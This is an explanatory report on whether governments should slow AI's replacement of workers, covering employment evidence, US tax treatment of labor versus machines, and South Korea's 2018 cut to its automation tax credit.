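# Should public policy slow the replacement of human workers by AI?

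## What slowing substitution means, and how fast AI is replacing work

A company that employs fifty people to answer customers' questions can now hand much of that work to an AI system. Economists call it substitution when AI or a machine does a task that a company used to pay a person to do. The company could instead choose augmentation, keeping the fifty and giving them the AI as a tool so that each answers more customers or takes on harder cases. A government can leave this decision to the company. It can also let the replacement go ahead and help the people who lose their jobs with cash, training or public work, or it can hold the replacement back by making it slower or more expensive.

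One reason to slow substitution is economic, since companies may automate faster, or further, than is good for people's overall welfare. Other reasons are political. People whose work others need have bargaining power, meaning they can win better terms because the other side would lose something if they refused to cooperate. They are also there when the work is done, so they can notice, question and stop harmful actions. The drawbacks of slowing substitution include lower output, higher prices, sometimes worse safety, and losing ground to foreign competitors.

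### Four policies that people confuse

An example with invented numbers helps distinguish the policies called slowing. Suppose each query to the support team costs the company $5.00 in wages and $0.40 in payroll tax when a person answers it, and $5.20 when an AI does. Switching to AI saves the company 20 cents per query only because of the tax, since the AI uses more resources than the person. The economist Raghuram Rajan notes in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026) that a US firm makes social security payments for every worker and none for AI.

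Removing a subsidy to automation ends such differences. The company then compares the team's cost of $5.00 with the AI's $5.20 and keeps the team. Once the AI's price falls to $2.00, removing the subsidy no longer protects the team's jobs.

An automation tax, a charge on replacing a worker's task with a machine or AI, can go further. If the AI costs $2.00 a query and the payroll tax is still in place, the charge would have to exceed $3.40 a query to save the team's jobs. Customers, owners, or the workers themselves, through lower wages, would pay for the more expensive service.

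When the law forbids a particular substitution, price no longer affects the decision. A requirement that a person answer the query, or sit in the cab of a truck, applies no matter how cheap or how good the machine becomes.

A policy to slow AI development itself would apply to the laboratories that build models. It would delay substitution across the economy, along with augmentation and every other use of stronger models. It would not protect the support team's jobs if existing models can already do the team's work.

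### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Whether the fifty jobs disappear depends on more than what the AI can do. Labor economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A support agent, for example, looks up orders, explains the returns policy, calms people down, decides on exceptions and tells the engineers what keeps breaking. Automation takes over some of these tasks, so the company needs fewer hours of human work for the same output.

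*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes two opposing forces that raise demand for workers. Cheaper production lowers prices or raises profits, and whoever gains spends the money on things that other people make. Economists call this the productivity effect. New technology also creates new tasks, such as checking what the AI tells customers. A study cited in the review found that Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%, because they used the machines to make new products rather than to cut staff.

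AI's effect on employment in a line of work depends heavily on how strongly demand responds to price. If AI halves the labor in each unit and the price halves too, employment holds up only if customers buy twice as much. Demand for software might grow that much. Tawil doubts that companies would litigate twice as much if legal services cost half as much, and in agriculture productivity grew so much faster than demand that employment collapsed. Customer support looks more like agriculture than software, since people mostly ask for help because something has gone wrong. Tawil notes that even many people who expect AI to spread slowly think customer-service jobs will decline significantly within fifteen years.

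The worst kind of automation for workers is so-so automation, which displaces them but barely lowers costs or raises output. In Tawil's stylized example, a store replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one employee to watch them. Output per worker rises, but employment falls because the kiosks create too few new tasks. If the kiosks also cost nearly as much as the cashiers did, the automation is so-so. Prices then don't fall, so shoppers have no extra money to spend on things that would create jobs elsewhere.

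Automation can also raise total output while lowering the labor share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. When a machine takes over a worker's task, much of the payment for that task goes to the machine's owner.

### Produce efficiently, then redistribute

The usual answer in economics is to let the company switch whenever the AI really is cheaper, then use taxes and transfers to compensate the people who lose out. At $2.00 a query, the switch saves $3.00 of resources each time. The government can tax part of that saving to compensate the fifty people in full, and everyone else keeps the rest. If the company has to keep spending $5.00, the $3.00 that could have paid for the compensation is lost.

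The arithmetic assumes that the fifty find other work worth about as much as their old work, but often people do not. Tawil points to research on telephone operators in the 1930s and on manufacturing workers who lost out to Chinese competition, many of whom struggled to find new jobs and had worse lives as a result. The company that automates does not bear that harm. Economists call this an externality, an effect of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Because of such externalities and a tax code that treats machines more lightly than labor, a company can profit from automation that makes society as a whole poorer. This argument implies that automation may be excessive by economists' own standard, and that slowing it somewhat would raise welfare.

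Compensation has a mixed record. Wage insurance, which pays cash to displaced workers who take a new job at a lower wage, seems to have raised the long-term earnings of people who lost work to trade. The gains from one important US retraining program faded, in part because the skills it taught became obsolete too. Tawil also writes that policymakers failed to shield, retrain or compensate workers effectively when robots or imports took their jobs.

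A second challenge to the usual answer starts from that failure. Redistribution has to win votes and survive later governments, and workers have historically pressed for it by threatening to withhold their labor. If nobody needs their labor, that threat has no force, and sharing the gains afterwards depends on the goodwill of those who hold them. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces people in them, extend this worry from wages to government. The historical record only partly supports the argument, because past policy failed workers in economies that still needed most people's labor. Something other than a general loss of bargaining power must explain much of that failure.

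Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, raises a similar concern in an essay described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). He wants full employment to come before cash payments because, in his words, "Tighter job markets give workers options." But he would spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on new jobs in caregiving, education and public services, which would keep labor scarce without slowing substitution. A person can therefore accept the concern about workers' power and still reject an automation tax.

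### How many firms use AI

The main official measure of AI use by firms in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI in any business function. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms said yes from December 2025 to early May 2026, and between 20% and 23% expected to be using it within six months. Large firms were much more likely to use AI. In May, according to Rajan's article in the Chicago Booth Review, 20% of firms with fewer than 20 employees used it, compared with 37% of those with at least 250. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* (2026), which charts the same survey, shows little change by August, when roughly a fifth of the smallest firms and a little over a third of the largest used AI.

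These percentages understate the share of people who work at a firm that uses AI, because large firms use it more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of a more detailed supplement to the survey, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The rate was 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

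The adoption figures also show little about how deeply firms use AI. A firm can answer yes if it uses AI in a single business function, and 57% of adopters in the supplement used it in three functions or fewer. Workers have often started using AI on their own. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, up from 33% in August 2024. None of these figures separates substitution from augmentation, which requires looking at employment.

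### What has happened to jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to automation by language models, then compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. Across all ages, it found no widespread displacement. Employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

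Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment among the exposed young workers is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The gap has opened mainly because firms hire fewer young people, and dismissals account for much less of it. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to complement their own work.

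Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal, with good reason. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of it appeared before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the rival explanation that high rates, not AI, stopped firms from hiring.

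In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for the effect in unemployment instead and did not find it. They used the government's monthly household survey to follow graduates aged 22 to 25 through June, July and August 2026, the months when a new class looks for work. Their unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

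Both findings can be true. A 23-year-old who cannot get a programming job may take a different one, which reduces the number of young programmers without adding to the number of unemployed graduates. The household survey is also imprecise for small groups, so it could miss a modest effect.

Evidence from elsewhere also differs between hiring and total employment. *Generative AI* (2026), by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, while total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. An October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

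Irwin and Brown summarize a November report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that gives a larger number. It found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 growth trend would predict. This gap includes the effects of anything that changed the trend, and the report itself mentions higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom.

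The national figures show no surge in joblessness. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Among people over 25 with at least a bachelor's degree, it was 2.4%. Unemployment fell because about a million fewer people were in the labor force, meaning either working or looking for work. The number of people with jobs also fell slightly over the year. Payrolls barely changed in November, shrinking by 6,000 after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year.

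### Why forecasts differ

People who read the same data disagree widely about the next ten years, and Tawil sorts them into three camps. The alarmed think AI will replace a large part of white-collar labor within roughly a decade. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. The patient expect both displacement and augmentation, spread over several decades. The excited expect AI to create more work than it removes. Some of them trust markets to bring this about, while others, such as the economist David Autor, expect it only if institutions steer AI toward useful augmentation.

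They disagree first about how soon capable models will produce finished work. Two tests from March 2026 gave very different results. On a set of professional tasks, expert judges rated the output of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as good as or better than a human's 83% of the time. On freelance projects that would take a person several days, the best system met the human standard in about 4% of cases. Newer models have since replaced both systems, so the exact scores now matter less than the gap between performance on well-specified tasks and on whole projects.

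The other disagreement is whether new work appears fast enough to make up for the work AI replaces, which in the task model depends on demand and new tasks.

Tawil thinks that if the alarmed camp is right, governments would need some mix of selectively slowing adoption, creating jobs, matching people to them and redistributing the gains. The patient camp regards limits on AI's development or spread as premature and probably counterproductive, and the excited camp would rather help people move. Tawil does not choose between the camps, and recommends better data and trials of wage insurance and training, which would be useful whichever camp proves right.

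In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) combine views from different camps. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast models improve. In medicine, for instance, AI may well find candidate drugs faster, but those drugs will still spend years in clinical trials. This version of the patient view is harder to refute with a new benchmark result, because it does not depend on the models being weak.

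They also criticize two groups who want to slow AI down. One focuses on slowing AI capabilities and, they argue, neglects everything between a capable model and a changed society. The other tries to limit adoption and treats existing professions and procedures as fixed. They grant that slowing "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts," but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI.

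If organizations are already slow to change, a government gains less by slowing them further. The payroll data suggest that hiring is an exception. Rebuilding a support department around AI takes years of work on software, procedures and liability, but a manager who expects to need fewer people can stop recruiting immediately. Young workers can therefore lose the chance to enter an occupation well before the firm reorganizes, and a law that only restricts dismissals would not help them.

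## The United States tax code: lighter taxes on machines than on workers

A tax on wages raises the cost of both hiring and keeping workers, so it can affect young people looking for a first job in a way that a law against dismissals cannot. The United States taxes wages but lets companies deduct the full price of most machines and software in the year they buy them. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue that this combination has led companies to automate more than is good for society. They measured how heavily the government taxes labor and capital, then used an economic model to calculate what the two rates should be.

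### How they measured the two rates

Acemoglu and colleagues compare effective tax rates, meaning the tax that labor or an investment bears after deductions, credits and write-offs. For labor, they start with everything an employer pays for a worker and work out how much of it reaches the worker. Payroll taxes take 15.3% of salary. For income tax, they use about 10%, the average for people below the 95th percentile of income, because middle earners hold most of the jobs that machines might take over. Benefits such as health insurance are untaxed, but research suggests that workers value a dollar of them at only about 65 cents, and they treat the other 35 cents like a tax. That adds about three percentage points and brings the rate to 25.5%. No government collects those three points, so the tax in the ordinary sense is somewhat lower.

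A person who takes a job can also lose means-tested public benefits, which works like a further tax on employment. The government spends about $4,900 a year on these benefits for each person who stops working, or roughly 8% of an average worker's pay. Counting them raises the tax rate on labor to 33.5%.

The effective tax rate on capital is the share of an investment's return, after wear and tear, that goes to taxes. If a machine earns 5% a year and investors keep 4.5%, the rate is 10%. The calculation includes the corporate income tax, investors' taxes on dividends, capital gains and interest, and the income tax that owners pay on profits from businesses not subject to the corporate tax. Deductions for interest and write-offs for equipment lower the rate. For software and equipment, the rate was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law. More generous write-offs explain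 about half of the decline.

### How bonus depreciation works

A company that buys a machine normally deducts the price from its taxable profit over several years. Bonus depreciation lets it deduct a set share of the price immediately. Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, give the example of a $1,000 computer with a five-year schedule, bought by a firm that pays tax at 35%. Without the bonus, the firm deducts $200 a year and saves $70 in tax each year, or $350 in all. With a 50% bonus, it deducts $500 at once and spreads the other $500 over the five years, so it deducts $600 in the first year and $100 in each of the next four.

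The firm still saves $350 in total, but it gets more of it early. If it discounts future money at 7% a year, the tax savings are worth $307.10 without the bonus and $328.55 with it. A 100% bonus would give it the full $350 in the first year. A lower tax rate makes the bonus less valuable. At 21%, the federal corporate rate since 2018, a full write-off of the same computer is worth about $26 more than the ordinary schedule.

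A full, immediate write-off cancels the corporate tax on an investment that earns just enough to be worth making. Through the deduction, the government in effect pays 21% of the machine's price, and it later takes 21% of what the machine earns, so the company earns the same return on its own money as it would without the tax. If the company borrowed the money and deducts the interest too, the tax can turn into a small subsidy.

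Congress set the bonus at 30% in 2002, changed it several times, and raised it to 100% for 2018 through 2022. The rate then began to fall. Thomson Reuters' *IRS Provides Guidance on Post-OBBB Bonus Depreciation* says the rate for 2025 was due to be 40% until the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a 2025 tax law, permanently restored 100% for property a business acquires after January 19, 2025. The write-off covers computer software and equipment with a tax life of 20 years or less, according to BDO's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Expands 100% Depreciation Expensing Opportunities*.

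MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) gives today's tax rates as 25.5% on workers and 5% on machines. Both figures are 2020 estimates, although the rule that produced the 5% is back in force.

### A task where the wrong method is cheaper

The dollar amounts in this example are invented. A company pays $100 in wages, taxes and benefits to have a worker pack a batch of orders. At an effective tax rate of 25.5%, the worker gets $74.50, which is just enough to make the work worthwhile. A machine that packed the same batch would lose $76 of its value through wear, and the people who financed it would need a return of $18 after tax. The machine therefore uses $94 of resources, compared with $74.50 for the worker.

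The tax on labor applies to everything the employer spends on the worker, while the tax on capital applies only to the investors' return and not to the $76 of wear. At the 10% rate of the 2010s, the machine has to earn $20 beyond its wear to leave investors with $18, so it costs the company $96. The company buys the machine because it saves $4 compared with employing the worker, even though the machine uses $19.50 more in resources.

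| | Worker | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Resources used | $74.50 | $94.00 |
| Cost to the company at the rates of the 2010s | $100.00 | $96.00 |
| Cost to the company at the model's best rates | $91.10 | $100.54 |

The last row uses the rates that Acemoglu and colleagues consider best, 18.22% on labor and 26.65% on capital, and holds the after-tax income of the worker and investors constant. At those rates, the company keeps the worker. Most of the bias in this example comes from the tax on labor. Abolishing the tax on capital would save the company only $2 a batch.

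### Where the best rates come from

In the model, the government must raise a fixed amount of revenue and chooses the tax rates that leave households best off. A tax does less damage when it falls on something people will keep supplying anyway. The elasticity of supply measures how strongly supply responds. It is roughly the percentage by which supply rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1%. Acemoglu and colleagues use 0.7 for labor and 0.65 for capital.

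They also assume that the labor market produces too few jobs even without taxes, because wages are higher than what workers give up by working. Their evidence is that people who lose a job typically suffer a lasting loss of earnings of 5% to 25%, and they use the midpoint of 15%. With *t* for the tax rate and *e* for the elasticity, the best rates satisfy:

- capital: *t* / (1 − *t*) = *m* / *e*
- labor: *t* / (1 − *t*) = *m* / *e* − *f*

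Here *m* is larger when the government needs revenue more badly, and *f* is larger when the labor market works less well. The published results imply that *m* is about 0.236 and *f* about 0.115. For capital, 0.236 divided by 0.65 is 0.363, which corresponds to a tax rate of 26.65%. For labor, 0.236 divided by 0.7, minus 0.115, is 0.222, which corresponds to about 18.2%. Without *f* the two rates would be nearly the same, so the case for taxing labor less than capital depends on the labor market working poorly, but the case for moving the rates closer together does not.

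Moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best tax rates would raise employment by 4.02% and the labor share by 0.78 percentage points. Households would benefit about as much as from a 0.38% increase in consumption.

### Why an automation tax is second-best

If Congress will not change the rates on labor and capital, an automation tax can undo part of the damage. The best rate in the model is 10.15%, so companies automate a task only if that cuts its cost by more than 10.15%. The company with the packing machine, which saves 4%, would keep its worker, while a company that could halve its costs would still automate. In the model, this tax raises employment by 1.14% and the labor share by 1.93 percentage points.

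The automation tax works because companies replace workers with machines up to the point where the two cost about the same. Stopping the last few of these replacements loses very little output (0.10% in the model) because they were so-so automation. The gain from keeping the workers is larger, since there were already too few jobs and the workers keep paying tax. As the tax rises, it also blocks replacements that save a lot of money, so more output is lost.

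An automation tax is therefore second-best, meaning the best policy available when the direct remedy is not. It gives households a gain of 0.09%, about a quarter of what they would get from the best rates. Once those rates are in place, an automation tax brings no further gain in the model. The labor share is a poor guide to which policy is better, because it rises more under the automation tax even though employment and household welfare rise less.

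The model's automation tax also differs from a higher tax on all machines. If the government cannot cut labor taxes, the best policy in the model combines a 12.9% automation tax with a slightly lower tax on capital, 8.39% instead of 10%. Better equipment in tasks that machines already do makes the whole economy more productive and raises demand for workers in the remaining tasks.

### The cost of each job

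Congress defended its capital tax cuts partly as a way to create jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues used the model to compare the cuts made between 2000 and the mid-2010s with other policies that would have reduced revenue by the same amount.

| Change from the tax system of 2000 | Rise in employment | Revenue lost per job |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cut in the capital rate, from 20% to 10% | 1.01% | $162,851 |
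| Cut in the labor rate, from 25.5% to 21.09% | 3.56% | $45,954 |
| Cut in the capital rate to 8.58%, with an 11.42% automation tax | 2.43% | $67,316 |
| The model's best rates | 5.06% | $32,378 |

The labor tax cut creates more than three times as many jobs for the same money, partly because it reduces automation while the capital tax cut increases it.

All of these numbers come from the model. *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, by Garrett, Ohrn and Suarez Serrato, estimates the cost from actual outcomes, comparing US counties that gained more from faster write-offs with those that gained less. Its estimate is $53,000 per job, a third of the model's figure for the capital tax cuts and not much more than the model's figure for the labor tax cut. This method can count jobs that moved between counties as new jobs, so the national cost per job may be higher. Even so, the gap between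 the two estimates for capital tax cuts is a reason to distrust the model's ranking of the capital and labor cuts.

### Is there really a bias?

The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, denies that the tax code favors automation. It argues that companies have always been able to deduct wages in full, and that the 2025 law only gave short-lived equipment the same treatment. Michel also stresses in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that companies deduct wages in the year they pay them.

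They are right about the corporate tax. ITEP, a think tank on the other side of the debate, compares a $500,000 machine, which a company deducts immediately, with $500,000 in wages, paid and deducted over ten years. This example does not show a bias, because the company deducts both expenses when it pays them. The gap between 25.5% and 5% arises mostly outside the corporate tax. Workers owe payroll and income taxes on their wages, even though the company deducts those wages from its profits. Investors' returns are taxed much more lightly, partly because households directly held only 37% of corporate shares in 2018. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the rest were held in funds and accounts that owe no further tax.

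Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* objects that labor and capital both face top federal rates of about 40%, and attributes most of the apparent gap to the timing of deductions. Those top rates apply to highly paid people and very profitable investments. A machine that barely pays for itself is taxed much less because of the write-off, and these are the machines whose purchase depends on taxes.

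The economist Eric Zwick, one of two commentators whose responses were published with Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, also raised a concern about timing. Bonus depreciation changes when a company takes its deductions but not how much it deducts, so it is worth little when interest rates are low, as they were in the 2010s. For the $1,000 computer at a 21% tax rate, a full write-off gains the company $26 at a 7% discount rate but only $12 at 3%. Zwick suspected that the paper overstated the write-offs' effect on the tax rate, though he agreed that the tax burden on capital had fallen.

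He and other economists also questioned the elasticity of 0.65 for capital. Most economists think capital responds to taxes more than labor does, and one study Zwick cites put the elasticity between 6 and 14. Robert Hall suggested that if it were infinite, the best tax on capital would be about 10%. Daron Acemoglu replied that a single company may find capital easy to get, but the total that savers supply responds much less. *Inelastic Capital* (Gomez and Gouin-Bonenfant, 2026) gives him some support by arguing that the supply of new capital is not perfectly elastic. The elasticity greatly affects how far to raise the tax, but even Hall's 10% is twice the 5% estimated for equipment since the 2017 law.

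The assumption about the job market is just as important. Lawrence Katz, the other commentator, pointed out that American workers have lost bargaining power in recent decades. If so, wages are now closer to what workers give up by working, and the case for taxing labor especially lightly is weaker. Capital markets also have problems, and when Acemoglu and colleagues assumed that these were as large as those in the job market, the gains from the best tax rates fell by about half.

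Both commentators doubted that an automation tax could work in practice. Tax officials cannot easily tell which software replaces people, and the same program may help one worker and displace another. Katz added that French research suggests automation with modest savings can protect jobs in industries that face foreign competition. Zwick expected companies to relabel their purchases, because consultants already help them reclassify parts of buildings as equipment to get bonus depreciation. He was confident the tax would create work for accountants. Acemoglu conceded that whether the tax was practical needed more thought. If it proved unworkable, he said, cutting payroll taxes and the excessive subsidy to capital would still make people better off.

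### What happened in factories

Curtis and colleagues found that employment rose at the factories that gained most from bonus depreciation, relative to other factories, which suggests that cheaper equipment did not mainly lead companies to replace workers. Their comparison relied on differences in ordinary write-off schedules between industries. Companies normally deduct the cost of equipment for cutting timber over five years and equipment for making paper over seven, and the slower the schedule, the more a company gains from deducting at once. Using confidential census data from 1997 to 2011, the researchers compared the third of factories with the most to gain with the rest. The two groups had followed similar trends before the policy began.

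By 2011, the plants with the most to gain had increased their capital by 7.8% and their employment by 9.5% relative to the others. Jobs for production workers, whom machines are most likely to replace, grew by 11.5%. Lower costs allowed the plants to expand, which explains about 90% of the growth in production jobs. Productivity did not rise. Average pay fell by 2.7%, mainly because the plants hired more young and less educated workers.

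The rise in jobs does not by itself contradict Acemoglu and colleagues, whose model also predicts that capital tax cuts raise employment somewhat. The rise in *production* jobs is harder to reconcile with their view that the cuts encouraged a good deal of displacement. But the comparison shows only how some plants did relative to others, and a plant that expands may take customers and jobs from its rivals. The policy could therefore have created fewer jobs nationally than the difference between plants suggests.

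The evidence is also about ordinary factory equipment, as robots made up less than 0.3% of equipment investment worldwide in those years. Computers may have had a different effect. Zwick cites a study by Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang in which companies that bought more equipment in response to faster write-offs employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. A tax break specifically for automation equipment, such as the credit that South Korea cut in 2018, allows a more direct test.

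### AI bought as a service

A company that replaces its support team with AI usually pays another company for each query or month of use instead of buying machines. It deducts the fee as a running cost, just as it deducts wages. Bonus depreciation goes to the owner of the servers. The customer benefits only if competition forces the owner to pass on some of the saving, and even then only on the part of the price that pays for equipment. The price also covers electricity, engineers' salaries and buildings, which don't qualify for bonus depreciation.

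The 5% rate is therefore not the tax rate on an AI service. In *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* (2019), the law professor Daniel Hemel, who disputes that it does, asks whether a robot is capital or embedded labor. The people who build an AI system also pay income and payroll taxes, and the system's price reflects their wages. But they do much of their work once, while the system can answer millions of queries, so the wages behind each query may be very small. A proper estimate would need the AI company's actual mix of costs, which the 2020 figures do not include.

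The part of the estimate that applies best to AI is the tax on workers. An employer owes a 7.65% payroll tax on an employee's wages but not on an AI service. That tax, the employee's equal share and the employee's income tax would all remain if Congress abolished bonus depreciation.

The job gains seen in factories are less likely in customer support. A new factory machine often needs people to run it, while a support system that works well needs few. The factories also hired because lower costs let them sell more, which is unlikely to happen in customer support. But some of the new jobs may be at other firms. Bijnens, Humlum and Vanormelingen (2026), in *Integrators*, suggest that companies often do not themselves hire the skilled workers their new machinery requires. If AI follows the same pattern, payroll data from the companies that buy it will miss some of the jobs it creates.

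### Neutral taxes and slower automation

People who call for neutral taxes want different things. The Tax Foundation considers taxes neutral when a company can deduct every cost as it arises, and the 2025 law moved the code in that direction. Revana Sharfuddin (2025) wants to extend this treatment to investment in workers, because a business can deduct the cost of an AI server at once but faces restrictions on deducting the cost of retraining its staff. Acemoglu and colleagues want the price a company pays for labor or capital to reflect its cost to society, which means taxing labor less and capital more.

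None of these reforms requires officials to decide whether a purchase replaces a worker or helps one. By contrast, a data center bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would single out AI equipment by denying businesses the full write-off. The Tax Foundation objects that it would draw arbitrary lines between companies and investments. By making computing more expensive, the bill would discourage uses of AI that help workers as well as uses that replace them.

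Neutral taxes slow automation only where taxes were driving it. If the packing machine improves until it needs half as much of every input, it costs the company about $50 a batch even at the model's best tax rates, while the worker costs $91. The company will therefore automate. A government that wants to keep the worker anyway has to go beyond neutral taxes, as it would for the support team once AI costs $2.00 a query. It needs a reason other than the tax code, such as the harm job loss does or the bargaining power workers lose.

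## South Korea's 2018 cut in tax credits for automation

In 2002, South Korea introduced a tax credit for companies that buy equipment to raise productivity, including industrial robots. Unlike the faster write-offs in the US tax code, a credit reduces the tax bill itself, on top of the ordinary deductions. In 2018, the government reduced the credit for medium-sized and large firms but not for small ones, so economists can compare firms that lost part of the subsidy with firms that kept all of it.

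Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* and found that companies installed far fewer robots after the cut. The evidence that companies hired people instead is weaker. A later version of the study is a chapter of Braun's *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026).

### What the government changed

| Firm size | Credit until 2017 | Credit from 2018 |
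|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% |
| Medium | 5% | 3% |
| Large | 3% | 1% |

Braun gives the example of a medium-sized firm that earns $400,000 before tax and spends $100,000 on automation. At a tax rate of 24%, it owes $96,000 before the credit. The old credit of $5,000 reduced the bill to $91,000, while the new credit of $3,000 reduces it to $93,000.

The government only reduced a subsidy and still paid part of the price of every qualifying robot. The press nevertheless called the change a robot tax, and Robotics and Automation News (2017) described South Korea as the first country to introduce one. The credit also covered much other equipment, including computer-controlled machine tools, automatic warehouses and machines for making computer chips.

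A new government took office in May 2017 and wanted to reduce inequality and help smaller firms compete with larger ones, so it cut the credit for medium-sized and large firms regardless of how much they had automated. If it had chosen firms that were already losing interest in robots, the comparison would show little about how the cut affected robot purchases.

A firm counts as small only if its sales and assets are below certain limits and it does not belong to a larger business group. A subsidiary of a large group could therefore lose part of its credit while an independent firm of the same size kept all of it, so the researchers could match affected firms with unaffected ones in the same industry that had similar assets, staff costs, investment and age.

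### Difference-in-differences

The researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Korean carmakers installed 1,000 robots a year before the cut and 792 after it, while Japanese carmakers went from 1,000 to 1,100. The researchers would assume that without the cut, Korean installations would also have grown by 10%, to 1,100. Because 792 is 28% below that, they would attribute a 28% reduction to the cut. A before-and-after comparison would show a fall of only 21%, because it would leave out the effect of whatever was raising robot use in both countries.

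Nobody can observe what Korean companies would have done without the cut, so researchers check whether the two groups followed similar trends before it. The groups roughly did from 2014 to 2017, but something else could still have affected only one of them from 2018 onward.

### Fewer robots and less investment

After the reform, Korean industries installed about 28% fewer robots relative to the same industries in Japan, or 30% according to the more detailed results in Braun's chapter. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 3% to 50% based on its standard error, and a second statistical method gave a decline that was not quite statistically significant. Within Korea, robot installations also fell more in industries where the cut affected a larger share of firms.

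Company accounts do not list robots separately, so for individual firms the researchers measured investment in all fixed assets, such as machinery, buildings and software. Affected firms reduced this investment by about 3 percentage points of their total assets, compared with similar unaffected firms. That is about half of what the average firm in the sample invested each year, which was 6% of its assets.

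The researchers then divided the firms by how easily they could raise money, using an index based on size and age, because larger and older firms usually find it easier to borrow. The table shows how affected firms changed relative to unaffected ones, with statistically significant results in bold.

| | All firms | Easier access to finance | Harder access to finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, in points of total assets | **−2.8** | +0.3 | **−5.5** |
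| Number of employees | +2.0% | **+4.4%** | +1.9% |
| Total staff costs | −0.3% | +1.3% | −0.4% |
| Sales | +1.1% | **+5.8%** | +1.3% |
| Operating profit | +6.2% | **+18.6%** | +3.3% |

On average, the cut had no detectable effect on employment. Holtmann and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2025 paper that affected firms "increased employment", but they later limit this result to firms with easier access to finance. Sales did not fall detectably, so there is no sign that the reform had greatly reduced affected firms' output by 2021.

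### Did workers take the place of robots?

Braun and her coauthors think firms with easy access to finance stopped buying robots of little value, hired people and spent the rest of the money on better equipment. This raised the firms' sales and profits, which suggests that the credit had encouraged wasteful automation. Firms with less access to finance could not make these changes and invested less.

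The data only partly support this account. If firms were replacing robots with people, one would expect investment to fall and employment to rise in the same firms. But employment rose in firms that had not reduced their investment, with no detectable increase in those that had. The firms that hired may have exchanged robots for other equipment, but nobody can check this without data on each firm's robots.

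The firms' sales also rose slightly more than their number of employees. If people had taken over work from machines, one would expect the firms to need more workers for each unit of sales, not fewer. They may have been growing for some other reason and hiring to keep up. An 18.6% rise in operating profit also seems too large to have come from giving up a few robots that barely paid for themselves. The researchers tried to trace the gains to changes in investment, but investment in these firms had hardly changed, so that analysis adds little.

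A second study, *The Welfare Effects of a Robot Tax* (2024), by Dongik Kang, Jung Hyuk Lee and Simon Quach, gives the employment result some independent support. It mostly compares firms on either side of the revenue limits, while the first study relies more on membership in a business group. According to Braun's summary, employment rose by about 3.8% in firms with revenue of 50 to 200 billion won (roughly $40 million to $150 million). These firms also adopted fewer robots, and earnings per worker fell.

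Both studies suggest that any extra jobs were poorly paid. In the first, the number of employees rose by 4.4% in firms with easier access to finance, but staff costs rose by only 1.3%, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. The new workers probably earned less than existing staff, although average pay could also have fallen because existing staff earned less. As with the US factories, some of the jobs may have come at the expense of competing firms.

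### Can two percentage points explain a 28% fall?

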